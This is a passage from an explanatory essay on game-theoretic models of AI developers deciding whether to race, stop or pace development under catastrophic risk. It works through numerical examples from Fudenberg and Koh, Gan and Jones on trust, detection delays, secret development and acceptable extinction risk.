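At odds of 0.09, joint stopping is no longer an equilibrium once ω passes about 0.43, an average news delay of 2.3 years. Being the first to stop becomes worthwhile only when ω reaches about 1.79, an average delay of about seven months. Between these two values, the developers race to ruin in every equilibrium. For example, two developers that could stop together if news took four years to arrive could not do so if it took one.

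The two thresholds meet at an average delay of about 13 months, where both are at about 12 per cent trust. When news arrives faster than that, the medium zone disappears and the low zone ends at the first-stop threshold. If trust is above that threshold but still too low for a joint stop, one developer can stop at once while the other waits for the news and then stops too.

The gains from faster detection do not equal the losses. If two stoppable developers stop together, the danger between them ends immediately. If one stops first and news takes six months on average, there is still a one-in-three chance that a disaster happens before the other finds out. The limit on endless racing is also weak at such low trust. At odds of 0.09, it is about 90 per cent with a six-month delay and 30 per cent with instant news.

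In the example, though, faster detection can do this damage only when trust is between about 7 and 12 per cent. Below that range, there is no joint-stopping equilibrium for faster detection to remove. Above it, as detection gets faster, stopping first becomes worthwhile before joint stopping fails, so there is no range of detection speeds in which the developers race in every equilibrium. Even instant detection does not remove the need for trust, since a developer will stop first only if it gives its rival at least about a 5 per cent chance of being stoppable.

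### How likely ruin remains

The three zones describe what stoppable developers do. They do not give the chance of avoiding disaster. A single never-stopping developer keeps the frontier moving, and under a constant hazard rate disaster then arrives sooner or later with certainty. Ruin is avoidable only if both developers are stoppable, which has probability p². Even in the best equilibrium, where every stoppable developer stops at once, the chance of ruin is therefore 1 − p²:

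| Trust | Highest chance that two stoppable developers race forever | Chance of ruin in the best equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 71% | 96% |
| 50% | 4% | 75% |
| 80% | 0.3% | 36% |
| 95% | 0.01% | 10% |

At 50 per cent trust, ruin is still three times as likely as survival, even though the figure in the middle column is only 4 per cent. Fudenberg and Koh's summary table presents the squared limit as a limit on ruin, but their proposition is narrower. It applies only when both developers are stoppable, and it counts only races that never end, so it leaves out disasters that strike before a stoppable developer has stopped.

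A stoppable developer sees a somewhat lower chance of ruin than an outside observer does, because it knows that it is stoppable itself. At 50 per cent trust, it puts the chance of ruin in the best equilibrium at 50 per cent, compared with the observer's 75 per cent. It still has good reason to stop, since stopping together is worth 5.37 to it and waiting for confirmation is worth 3.32.

The problem would grow with more developers. If five developers were each 90 per cent likely to be stoppable, and any one of them could bring ruin alone, there would be a 41 per cent chance that at least one would never stop. Past a moderate level of trust, better coordination among developers willing to stop removes little of the remaining danger, because most of it comes from the possibility that one is unwilling. Nothing inside the model can deal with that possibility; it would take an outside power, such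 as a government able to shut a developer down.

These figures assume that trust is accurate, so a developer with 50 per cent trust faces a stoppable rival half the time. But trust could also be too low. If both developers are stoppable but each thinks there is only a 5 per cent chance that the other is, they race to ruin. Raising trust to 50 per cent would then cut the chance of an endless race from 100 per cent to at most 4 per cent. Raising trust helps most when rivals are more willing to stop than they appear.

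### A rational rival who thinks the danger is small

A rational rival can also behave like the never-stopping type. It will race whatever others do if it believes, rightly or wrongly, that the danger is small compared with the gains from progress.

In the worked example the dividing line is α, the rate at which a developer's own progress raises its profit. Suppose that A estimates the hazard rate at 1 per year and B estimates it at 0.45. If A stops, B compares a safe profit worth 10 with racing on alone, which it values at 1/(0.1 + 0.45 − 0.5), or 20. B races on, so A's restraint has no effect on it. B does this despite expecting a 36 per cent chance of disaster within a year, because it expects its profit to grow faster than the danger accumulates.

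While B holds this belief, A should count B among the never-stopping rivals when setting p. A therefore has to be confident about a rival's beliefs about danger and its expected profits, as well as its rationality. This condition is much more demanding than "perceived rationality" suggests, and p may be well below the probability that a rival is sane and well run.

B differs from the never-stopping type if its belief can change, because evidence of danger could then persuade it to stop. B may also just stop later than A. Suppose that the hazard rate grows by a factor of e^0.4, or about 1.5, each year, and that B always estimates it at half of A's figure. B's estimate then reaches any given level about 1.7 years after A's does, a delay that could be fatal.

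Developers' beliefs about danger are also likely to be linked. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, whether one developer is stoppable is independent of whether the other is. Real developers may see the same accidents and test results, so one that finds them alarming has some reason to think its rival will too. Suppose each developer has a 50 per cent chance of being stoppable, but an 80 per cent chance if the other is. Both are then stoppable 40 per cent of the time, up from 25 per cent under independence, and the chance of ruin in the best equilibrium falls from 75 to 60 per cent. A stoppable developer's trust in its rival would be 80 per cent, far above either threshold.

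### Older work on mistrust

David Kreps and Robert Wilson's work inspired the never-stopping type. In their *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982), a monopolist faces a series of possible competitors, who think there is a small chance that it actually prefers a price war to sharing the market. A monopolist with ordinary preferences then fights early competitors to look tough and deter later ones. In the AI race, by contrast, a stoppable developer wants its rival to know that it is stoppable, because the rival has no reason to stop if the developer seems unlikely ever to do so.

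A more closely related model appears in *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004), by the economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström. Two countries each decide once, at the same time, whether to acquire new weapons. Each almost always prefers that neither does, but there is a small chance that a country wants the weapons whatever the other does. Baliga and Sjöström found conditions under which even a very small chance of this makes an arms race certain.

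The reason is that their countries also differ in how readily they arm, so fear can spread from one kind of country to the next. To see how, suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 per cent of AI developers never stop and the other 90 per cent stop only if they are confident enough that their rival will. The confidence they require is spread evenly between 20 and 100 per cent. At most 90 per cent stop, so developers who require more than 90 per cent confidence race. That leaves at most 79 per cent who stop, so those who require more than 79 per cent confidence race too. Repeating this step lowers the share to 66, 52, 36 and then 18 per cent. Every developer requires at least 20 per cent confidence, so nobody stops.

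Fudenberg and Koh's stoppable developers all have the same payoffs, which keeps fear from spreading in this way. If real developers differ in how they weigh danger against profit, the trust needed for a joint stop could be far higher than 9 per cent. Countries in Baliga and Sjöström's game, however, choose only once and cannot follow each other's example. A developer has a way out of the spiral that those countries lack if it can stop and others can see this and follow. Baliga and Sjöström also found that if the chance that a country is determined to arm is small enough, talks before the decision can make an arms race very unlikely, even though neither side has to do what it says.

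The political scientist Andrew Kydd studied the same problem between states in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). Kydd defines trust as the belief that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it. A state cooperates only when this belief exceeds a threshold that depends on the state's payoffs, and the thresholds in the AI race work the same way. Kydd also examined how a state can raise the other side's trust. It can make a concession small enough to survive if the other side exploits it, but large enough that a state with aggressive plans would not make it. Kydd's main example is the end of the Cold War, when Mikhail Gorbachev's arms reductions and troop withdrawals helped persuade Western governments that Soviet aims had changed.

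Developers in Fudenberg and Koh's model can only race at full speed or stop for good, so a developer that wants to prove it is willing to stop must take the whole risk at once.

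## Can developers slow down together instead of stopping for good?

A developer that can slow down and later speed up again can show restraint in smaller steps. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study developers that have this choice. Their model is also closer to what several heads of AI companies called for in 2026, which was to keep development at a pace that safety work can match rather than end it. Fudenberg and Koh ask when two developers that care only about profit would keep to such a pace without a government forcing them to.

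### A race with a safety line

In this model, each developer chooses a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment. Speed 1 is racing and speed 0 is a pause, which the developer can end at any time. A developer that races for one unit of time adds one unit of capability.

Safety work, meaning research on controlling AI and the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1, whatever the developers do. Its progress sets a safety line. There is no danger while the frontier is on or below this line. Above it, both developers face a hazard rate that stays the same or rises as the distance grows. Pacing means moving along the line at speed g.

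As before, α is a developer's own gain and β is the damage to its rival, but both are now measured per unit of capability. If both developers move at the same speed, each one's profit grows at that speed multiplied by α − β.

This example uses α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = 0.5 and a constant hazard rate of 0.9 above the line. The developers start level with each other on the line, and each earns 1 per unit of time.

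- If both pace, profit grows at 0.5 without danger. This is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) = 1/2.5, or 0.40.
- If both race, profit grows at 1 and the hazard rate is 0.9. This is worth 1/(r − (α − β) + λ) = 1/2.9, or about 0.345.

Pacing is worth 16 per cent more than racing, even though racing makes profit grow twice as fast. A race eventually ends in disaster, after 1.1 units of time on average.

The length of a time unit is unspecified. If it is a year, r = 3 describes a very impatient developer that values a profit one year away at only 5 per cent of the same profit today. If it is ten years, the same numbers correspond to a discount rate of 30 per cent a year and a hazard rate of 9 per cent a year.

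### One number for a rising danger

The danger would probably grow as the frontier pulled away from safety work. To compare such cases, Fudenberg and Koh use the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard rate that would make racing worth exactly what it is worth under the actual, rising hazard. If V is the value of racing together from the safety line, then

$$\lambda^{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{V}-(r-\alpha+\beta).$$

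With V = 1/2.9, this gives 2.9 − 2 = 0.9, as it should for a constant hazard of 0.9.

In Fudenberg and Koh's own version of the example, the hazard rate starts at zero and rises by about 6.41 per unit of distance above the line. When developers race, that distance grows at speed 1 − g, which is 0.5 here, so the hazard rate passes 0.9 after about 0.28 units of time and reaches 3.2 after one unit. Racing is still worth about 0.345, so the effective hazard is again 0.9.

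The effective hazard is the average hazard rate over the race, weighted by the discounted profit a developer expects at each moment. Dangers late in the race count for little because the developer discounts them and may not survive to face them. A race that starts out almost safe and later becomes extremely dangerous can therefore have a low effective hazard.

### Where racing and pacing are equilibria

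Fudenberg and Koh begin with simple strategies that depend only on the developers' current capabilities and the position of the safety line. They compare universal racing, in which both developers race in every situation, with a pacing pattern. In the pacing pattern, both developers pace when they are level and on the line. When one is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader does whatever is best for itself given how the other behaves.

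| Effective hazard | In the example | Which patterns are equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | below 0.5 | universal racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1.0 | both |
| Above (1 − g)α | above 1.0 | pacing only |

The lower cutoff comes from what a developer can secure without its rival's help. If it races from the line, the rival cannot go any faster, so the danger is the same as in a joint race and its own profit is at least as high. A developer will therefore not pace forever if pacing is worth less than a joint race. A joint race adds (1 − g)(α − β) to the growth of profit compared with pacing, but it exposes both developers to the hazard, so pacing is worth more once the effective hazard exceeds that amount. At a hazard rate of 0.3, racing is worth 0.435 and pacing 0.40, so both developers race.

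To find the upper cutoff, suppose the rival always races. As in the model from *Racing to Ruin*, where developers can only race or stop for good (the "stopping model" below), a developer level with or behind the rival gains no safety by holding back alone. But if a leader on the line drops to speed g, there is no danger while it stays ahead. It gives up growth of (1 − g)α to escape the hazard. Above the cutoff this is worthwhile, so the leader paces for a while even as the rival closes in, and universal racing is no longer an equilibrium. The rival's damage β does not affect this cutoff because the rival races either way.

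The upper result rules out everyone racing in every situation, but some of the remaining equilibria may still be unsafe.

These regions match the games in the earlier two-by-two tables. Suppose that two level developers on the safety line each had to choose once between pacing forever and racing forever. The payoffs would be:

| Constant hazard rate | T: race while the rival paces | R: both pace | P: both race | S: pace while the rival races | Game |
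|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.30 | deadlock |
| 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.26 | prisoner's dilemma |
| 1.2 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.24 | trust dilemma |

If the two developers chose only once, with a hazard rate of 0.9, both would race. They can do better in Fudenberg and Koh's model because they choose again at every moment and can respond to each other.

### When a leader waits for its rival

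A leader that paces gives up its lead, because the follower races until it catches up. Whether pacing is worthwhile depends on what the follower does after that. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, the leader is on the safety line and 0.1 units ahead, and the follower needs 0.2 units of time to catch up. Racing at once is worth 0.345 to the leader. Pacing is worth 0.370 if the follower also paces after catching up, but 0.340 if the follower keeps racing.

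The same calculation for other leads, with the constant hazard rate of 0.9, gives:

| Lead | Wait, and the follower then paces | Wait, and the follower then races | Race at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.370 | 0.340 | 0.345 |
| 0.2 | 0.353 | 0.337 | 0.345 |
| 0.3 | 0.344 | 0.335 | 0.345 |
| 0.5 | 0.337 | 0.334 | 0.345 |

Waiting is never worthwhile for the leader if the follower will keep racing. If the follower will pace, the leader lets it catch up when the lead is smaller than about 0.29 and races to keep a larger lead. A large lead takes so long to close that the benefits of pacing together come too late to justify waiting. Above the upper cutoff, a leader on the line waits no matter how far behind its rival is.

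The follower has its own reason to keep racing while it is behind. If it slowed down, the gap would stay wide for longer and the leader would be less willing to wait.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a long lead had the opposite effect. Their frontrunner could pause because it would probably still win. Fudenberg and Koh's race has no finish, and a developer's profit depends on its lead at every moment, so a developer with a long lead has reason to protect it. The two results suggest that a frontrunner's willingness to slow down depends on whether it expects a decisive victory or a market in which it must stay ahead.

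### Pausing too late

In the stopping model, the danger ends as soon as both developers stop. In this model, it continues during a pause while the frontier is still above the safety line, because the danger comes from having capabilities that safety work has not caught up with.

Suppose the developers are level with each other but already a distance D above the line. If both pause, safety work takes D/g units of time to catch up, and the hazard continues until then. In the example, with D = 0.05, pausing and then pacing is worth 0.354, still more than racing. With D = 0.1 it is worth only 0.322, so they race. The switch to racing comes at about D = 0.062, where a pause would last 0.12 units of time and carry an 11 per cent chance of disaster.

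If one unit of capability takes a year of full-speed work, 0.062 units takes about three weeks. Developers that overshoot by more than that keep racing, even though racing leads to certain disaster, because pausing would mean giving up growth and staying in danger for too long. If the danger ended whenever both paused, they would be willing to wait after overshooting by up to about 0.29 units, nearly five times as much.

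A leader above the line may also delay its pause. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's charts, safety advances at 0.9 of full speed, the hazard rises steadily with distance, and the effective hazard is just above the upper cutoff. The leader races further above the line before pausing to let the follower and safety work catch up. So pacing can begin with an increase in danger, even where universal racing is not an equilibrium.

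### The threat of renewed racing

Developers can also respond to their rival's past behavior. Fudenberg and Koh consider a rule that game theorists call a grim trigger, in which both developers pace until either breaks away, and then both race forever. Abraham and colleagues' repeated game has the same kind of rule.

In the example, a developer that follows the rule has an expected payoff of 0.40. If it breaks away, its rival sees this at once and races too. The developer's expected payoff would then be only 0.345, so it keeps pacing.

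The threat works only if the rival would carry it out. The rival would do so if the hazard rate is at most (1 − g)α, because racing is then the best reply to a developer that races. A joint race also gives each developer its lowest payoff in any equilibrium, so no credible threat could be harsher. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, when the hazard rate never exceeds this level, the developers can pace forever in equilibrium if and only if pacing is worth at least as much to each as racing at every point. In the example, this gives the same lower cutoff of 0.5. Their proof also covers many other relationships between profit and capability.

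Under the grim trigger, however, both developers race to disaster if one briefly exceeds the agreed speed by mistake. Under the simpler pacing pattern, a developer that has moved slightly ahead waits for its rival, and both then return to the safety line. Real developers could easily misjudge each other's speed, so they would have good reason to prefer the pacing pattern.

Memory can also support cooperation that makes the danger worse. Fudenberg and Koh describe an equilibrium in which the developers take turns, with one racing while the other pauses. This equilibrium requires r + λ < α, so that a developer's discounted profit rises during its own turn even after allowing for the danger.

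For example, when α = 2, β = 1.5, r = 1, g = 0.5 and the hazard rate is 0.5, pacing is worth 1.33 to each developer and taking turns is worth more than 2. But when they take turns, one of them is always racing, so their capabilities add up to the time elapsed and the frontier is always at least half of that. Safety work has covered exactly half, so the frontier is above the safety line at all but isolated moments. Disaster is therefore certain in the end, and the developers' cooperation benefits them but harms everyone else.

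If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, no threat can make developers pace forever. Fudenberg and Koh prove that these developers must race all the time if they start level on the line and r plus the effective hazard is greater than (α² + β²)/(α − β). With α = 2 and β = 1, that threshold is 5, and the example's r = 3 is too low, so their result leaves open whether developers in the example might hold back some of the time.

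They also calculate an upper limit on the chance of disaster by any given date. It applies to every equilibrium that starts level on the line when r is above α and g is above one half. The limit holds because a developer can pause alone and rely on its rival's wish to avoid disaster.

### How long a hidden race pays

The threat works less well if a developer can race in secret. Companies often use new models internally before they release them, so a rival may see only their older capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag L between developing a capability and releasing it. Profit and danger come only from released models, and a rival learns about a capability when its developer releases it.

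Suppose that one developer starts racing in secret. Its rival notices nothing until L has passed, and only then starts racing too. The example's numbers give the value of this plan, counting time from the first release that the secret race affects:

- For the first L units of time, the cheat's released models come from racing and its rival's come from pacing. Its profit grows at α − gβ = 1.5. With r = 3 and the hazard rate of 0.9, the discount on each unit of starting profit is 3 − 1.5 + 0.9 = 2.4.
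- After that, both release models that they developed at full speed. The cheat's profit grows at only 1, so the discount is 2.9, but it keeps a lead of (1 − g)L.

Together these give

$$B(L)=\frac{1-e^{-2.4L}}{2.4}+\frac{e^{-2.4L}}{2.9}.$$

Without a lag, B(L) is 0.345, the value of an open race. It rises towards 0.417 as the lag L grows. Pacing is worth 0.40, so it holds as long as B(L) is no greater than that. B(L) reaches 0.40 when e^(−2.4L) = 0.232, or L is about 0.61. By then, a developer that cheats would have built a lead of 0.30, which makes its profit about 36 per cent higher than in an open race between equals.

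If a unit is a year, the longest lag that pacing can survive is a little over seven months. If it is ten years, with rates to match, the limit is about six years. The limit also depends strongly on the danger:

| Constant hazard rate | Longest lag that pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | none |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 0.99 | 1.50 |
| 1.0 or more | any lag |

At 1.0 or more, even a permanent lead is not worth the danger, so a developer that expects its rival to pace will also pace, without any threat. Below 0.5, pacing fails even when everything is visible. Visibility therefore matters most between 0.5 and 1.0, where an outside evaluator working in the laboratory could in effect shorten the lag.

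A short lag makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it, because joint racing is also an equilibrium at every lag. This result uses Fudenberg and Koh's weaker test here, which checks only whether a developer could gain by changing its whole plan at the start.

The assumption that unreleased models are harmless is questionable. As evidence that internal and public capabilities differ, Fudenberg and Koh cite a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. That report is about the risk from AI agents that companies use internally. If internal models were dangerous too, a developer that raced secretly would risk disaster before earning anything from cheating. A developer that understood this risk would have less reason to cheat, and pacing could survive a longer lag.

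### What the ability to restart changes

A developer that stops permanently can no longer respond if its rival carries on, even though a permanent stop may seem a stronger commitment than a pause. Fudenberg and Koh's stopping model is directly comparable with the pacing model when safety work makes almost no progress, because pacing then means barely moving. With α = 2 and β = 1, the two cutoffs in this case are close to 1 and 2.

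Suppose the hazard rate is 1.5, r is 3 and each developer sees at once what the other does. Stopping together is worth 0.333 to each developer and racing together is worth 0.286, so both would prefer to stop together. But if stops are permanent, a developer whose rival has stopped gets 0.40 by racing on alone, and the rival cannot restart. As a result, both developers race forever in every equilibrium. If developers can restart, one that has stopped can respond to a rival that keeps racing by racing again, so stopping together is an equilibrium.

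A developer that can restart also loses less by finding out whether a rival can be trusted. In the pacing model, each developer knows that the other is rational, so neither has to consider that its rival might be a type that never stops. A rough calculation with the example's payoffs shows what might happen if there were such a type.

Suppose a developer tests its rival by pacing at first and going back to racing if the rival does not slow down. If it takes 0.05 units of time to see what the rival is doing, the test lowers the developer's payoff from 0.345 to 0.329 against a rival that never slows. Against a rival that is willing to pace, the developer gets 0.40 instead of the 0.353 it could get by racing until the rival noticed. The test is worthwhile once trust reaches about 25 per cent, or about 6 per cent if the developer can see its rival's speed within 0.01 units of time. A developer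 that had to commit to pacing forever would not do so at any level of trust, because at this hazard rate a one-time choice between racing and pacing is a prisoner's dilemma.

### If safety work has no speed of its own

The results so far treat the speed of safety work as given, and they depend heavily on it. With α = 2, β = 1 and a hazard rate of 0.9, universal racing is the only one of the two patterns that is an equilibrium if g is below 0.1. Between 0.1 and 0.55, both patterns are equilibria, and above 0.55 only pacing is. Faster safety work makes a race somewhat less dangerous, but it also lets developers grow faster while staying safe. Fudenberg and Koh show that the second effect is at least as strong as the first, so faster safety work favours pacing. (It need not remove the racing equilibrium, though. When the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily with distance, universal racing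 can remain an equilibrium even if safety work is almost as fast as full-speed development.)

Some safety research may be possible only on the most capable models. In the extreme case, safety work advances only when the frontier does, and half as fast. A developer can then stay level with the safety line only by not advancing at all, so pacing becomes the same as stopping.

In a less extreme case, safety work moves at 0.3 when the frontier stands still and at 0.7 when the frontier moves at full speed. Developers could then pace at 0.5, as in the example. But if they overshot, safety work would catch up with them at only 0.3, so a pause would take longer. They would be willing to wait only if they were at most 0.037 ahead of safety work, instead of 0.062.

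If safety progress depends on money, each developer has a reason to let the other pay, because raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the value of pacing from 0.40 to 0.417 for both, whoever pays. With a hazard rate of 0.9, the same increase would also mean that both racing is no longer an equilibrium. The two developers might therefore spend too little on something that would protect them both.

In the preprint *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) treats safety as knowledge that a laboratory builds with its own computing power. A laboratory that pauses avoids the danger of training a stronger model, but it still faces the danger of having its current model in use. The pause lowers the total risk only if the new safety knowledge removes more danger from later development than the laboratory faces while it waits, so a pause in which safety research produces nothing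 raises the total risk.

The main numbers in Gan's scenario are judgments taken from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the scenario, AI developed at full speed goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of disaster along the way.

At the start, a month of safety research at the usual level removes 8.3 per cent of all later danger. The remaining hazard adds up to 1.39, and a month's pause reduces it by 0.117 after subtracting the small danger of waiting. The benefit shrinks as the current model becomes more dangerous and less development remains. After month 15.9, a pause at the usual level of safety research adds to the risk. Developers in Fudenberg and Koh's model can also pause too late, but for a different reason. They keep racing because waiting is worth less to them, even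 though racing forever means certain disaster. In Gan's scenario, the danger ends when development is complete, so developers can escape it by finishing sooner.

Developers sometimes argue that they must keep advancing because better models make better safety research possible. Gan's scenario gives this argument limited support. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end, a year-long pause still works best at the beginning. The best time moves to month 9.2 only if half of the early knowledge also becomes useless as models advance. Even then, pausing at month 9.2 reduces risk by 47.9 percentage points, compared with 44.8 for pausing at the beginning. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so a developer would have to choose its pace without knowing this.

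Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses a similar scenario to study three competing laboratories. When a rule raises the share of computing power that each must use for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the chance of disaster falls only from 75 to 53.6 per cent, because the laboratories respond by raising the share they use to make models more capable from 50 to 75 per cent. With the same share used for safety and a common limit on speed, the chance would be 4.1 per cent.

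This appears to contradict Fudenberg and Koh's finding that faster safety work favours pacing, but the models differ. Each laboratory in Gan's model chooses a single level of effort for the whole race, so none can threaten to speed up if another does. One laboratory's restraint therefore achieves much less than a common rule. Safety work in Gan's model also reduces the danger at every speed without ever removing it, which makes racing less risky, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's it raises the highest speed at which developers face no danger, which makes pacing more profitable. Spending more on safety is therefore more likely to slow a race if it can make a given level of capability safe, and not just less dangerous.

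## Which matters more, the danger or the developers' patience?

Danger and impatience reduce the value of a risky profit in the same way, but they have very different effects on when a race stops.

### The discount rate cancels when stops are visible

In the simplest version of Fudenberg and Koh's stopping model, each developer learns immediately when the other stops, and each knows that the other is rational. If the danger eventually outgrows the gains from progress, the race ends with the frontier between a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the level of technology at which a developer would stop if its rival had made no progress since the start. The ceiling is the level at which a developer tied with its rival would stop if the rival's technology stayed there. Neither developer goes past the ceiling, because each knows that if it stops there, the other will see this and stop too.

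The same comparison sets both limits. Suppose one developer is still racing, its rival has stopped, and another day of progress would raise all its later profits by 0.14 per cent (α = 0.5 per year). If the hazard rate is also 0.5, that day carries a 0.14 per cent chance of losing all those profits. The gain and the expected loss are equal, so this is where the developer stops. With r = 0.1 the safe profits are worth 10 and with r = 0.5 they are worth 2, but patience multiplies both sides by the same amount. The developer continues only if

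$$\frac{\alpha}{r}>\frac{\lambda}{r},\quad\text{or}\quad \alpha>\lambda.$$

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, each developer earns a share of a growing prize. When the two are level, racing raises a developer's profit at a rate of 0.8 per year. The hazard rate starts at 0.2 and grows by a factor of about 1.5 each year. The floor is then at 1.9 years of development and the ceiling at 3.5. Doubling the starting hazard brings them down to 0.9 and 1.7 years, while raising the discount rate from 10 to 50 per cent a year moves neither. (It can still affect where between the two limits the developers stop.)

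The discount rate cancels only because danger is the only downside of development in the model. If racing also cost a developer its whole current profit, with α = 0.5 as before, the developer would stop once the hazard rate reached α − r, which is 0.4 for r = 0.1. With r = 0.5 it would not race at all, because it would value future profit too little to give up profit now. Impatience could therefore shorten a race that needs heavy spending.

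### Patience matters when news is slow

If news of a stop takes time, a developer that stops first accepts losses now in return for safety later. The gain and the loss no longer fall on the same stream of profit, so the discount rate matters again. Even if both developers are certain that the other is rational, endless racing is an equilibrium when the detection rate is below

$$\bar\omega=\frac{r\alpha}{\lambda-\alpha+\beta}.$$

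In the earlier trust example (r = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25), this means an average delay of more than 15 years. With r = 0.5, an average delay of three years is enough.

The trust thresholds also depend on patience. The table below applies the same formulas to the pair in that example and to an invented, less patient pair whose r + λ is also 1.1. Both pairs have the same α and β and an average news delay of two years (ω = 0.5).

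| | Patient, more danger (r = 0.1, λ = 1.0) | Impatient, less danger (r = 0.5, λ = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Race forever | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| Stop unanswered | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Stop first | 3.24 | 1.08 |
| Wait for confirmation | 5.45 | 1.82 |
| Stop together | 10 | 2 |
| **Trust needed to stop together** | 9% | 71% |
| **Trust needed to stop first** | 17% | no amount is enough |

The first two rows are the same for both pairs because the danger never ends in those outcomes, so their values depend only on the sum r + λ. The other outcomes include a safe future, which is worth 10 to a patient developer and 2 to an impatient one. If the rival never stops, either kind of developer loses 0.44 by stopping. If the rival stops, a patient developer gains 4.55 by stopping with it instead of waiting for confirmation, while an impatient one gains only 0.18. For the impatient pair, stopping first is worth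 less than racing forever, even against a rival that is certain to follow, so no level of trust rules out an endless race between them.

Impatience explains only part of this difference, because the second pair also faces less danger. The gain from stopping together instead of waiting is

$$\frac{\lambda-\alpha}{r\,(r+\lambda-\alpha+\omega)}.$$

It falls by a factor of 25 between the two pairs. A factor of five comes from the higher discount rate. The other factor of five comes from λ − α, the margin by which the danger exceeds the gain from progress, which shrinks from 0.5 to 0.1. Changing one rate at a time separates the two effects:

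| | λ = 1.0 | λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| **r = 0.1** | 9% to stop together, 17% to stop first | 45% to stop together, 38% to stop first |
| **r = 0.5** | 26% to stop together, 72% to stop first | 71% to stop together, no amount to stop first |

Starting from the patient pair, cutting the hazard rate by 0.4 makes stopping together much harder (45 per cent) than raising the discount rate by 0.4 does (26 per cent). Stopping first is harder after the rise in the discount rate (72 per cent) than after the cut in the hazard rate (38 per cent). A developer that stops at the same time as its rival mainly has to compare λ with α. One that stops first must also wait through the delay, and the more impatient it is, the less it values the safety that follows.

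Greater danger can make up for developers' impatience. With r = 0.5, a hazard rate (λ) of about 1.7 would bring the trust they need to stop together back down to 9 per cent. But it would also leave them less time to stop, with a 57 per cent chance of disaster within six months, compared with 39 per cent at λ = 1.

### Patience in the pacing model

In the pacing model, the developers' patience has no effect on whether racing and pacing are equilibria if the danger above the safety line is constant. The discount rate does not appear in either cutoff, and it changes the effective hazard only if that danger varies.

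If the hazard rises with distance from the safety line, Fudenberg and Koh show that greater patience favours pacing. A patient developer gives more weight to the high danger late in a race. The effect is large in their example of a rising hazard, where the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0. Recalculating the effective hazard for other discount rates gives:

| Discount rate per unit of time | Effective hazard | Which patterns are equilibria |
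|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.26 | pacing only |
| 3 | 0.90 | both |
| 5 | 0.62 | both |
| 8 | 0.41 | universal racing only |

The changes come at discount rates of about 2.5 and 6.5, or 25 and 65 per cent a year if a unit of time is ten years. Two pairs of developers could therefore agree completely about the danger, yet one pair might pace while the other races to disaster.

Patience also affects how long developers can keep a new model secret and still sustain pacing, even when the hazard is constant. With a hazard rate of 0.9, the lag between developing and releasing a model can be at most 0.98 units of time at r = 2, 0.61 at r = 3 and 0.35 at r = 5, where a higher r means less patience. A developer that cheats gains immediately and suffers from the renewed race later, so the threat of that race deters impatient developers less.

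### One planner instead of two rivals

Fudenberg and Koh's treatment of disaster follows earlier models in which a single planner decides for everyone how much existential risk (the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss) to accept. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asks when such a planner should continue or stop rapid progress in AI. The numbers below come from the working-paper version, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023).

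In Jones's first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year for as long as society uses it, and each year of use carries a constant risk of extinction. The planner chooses how many years to use it. All the growth and all the risk then take effect at once, and the survivors consume the same amount forever. The planner should keep using AI as long as

$$\lambda\,v\le\text{growth rate},$$

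where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 in the United States, where a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year. The discount rate cancels here for the same reason as in the stopping model, and so does the size of the population.

How long the planner should continue depends on γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses value. With γ = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, so there is always more to gain. With γ above 1, wellbeing has an upper limit that even infinite consumption cannot exceed. As people grow richer, they then have less to gain from more consumption and more to lose by dying, so v rises quickly. For a risk of 1 per cent a year, Jones finds:

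| γ | Years of using AI | Growth in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

At 2 per cent a year the planner should not use AI at all, whatever the value of γ in the table, because 2 per cent times 6 is more than 10 per cent. Jones calls the two risk figures "completely made up", but they show how much a small change in the danger can matter. In this model, doubling the risk can cut the time the planner should use AI from 40 years to zero.

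Jones's second model makes the adoption of AI a single gamble. Either everyone dies immediately, or consumption grows at 10 per cent a year instead of 2 per cent. Jones also considers a more extreme success, in which consumption becomes infinite at once, and cases where AI halves the death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent a year. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth accepting:

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite consumption and half the deaths |
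|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or more, longer lives justify a far greater risk of extinction than even infinite wealth does, because the gain and the possible loss are both years of life.

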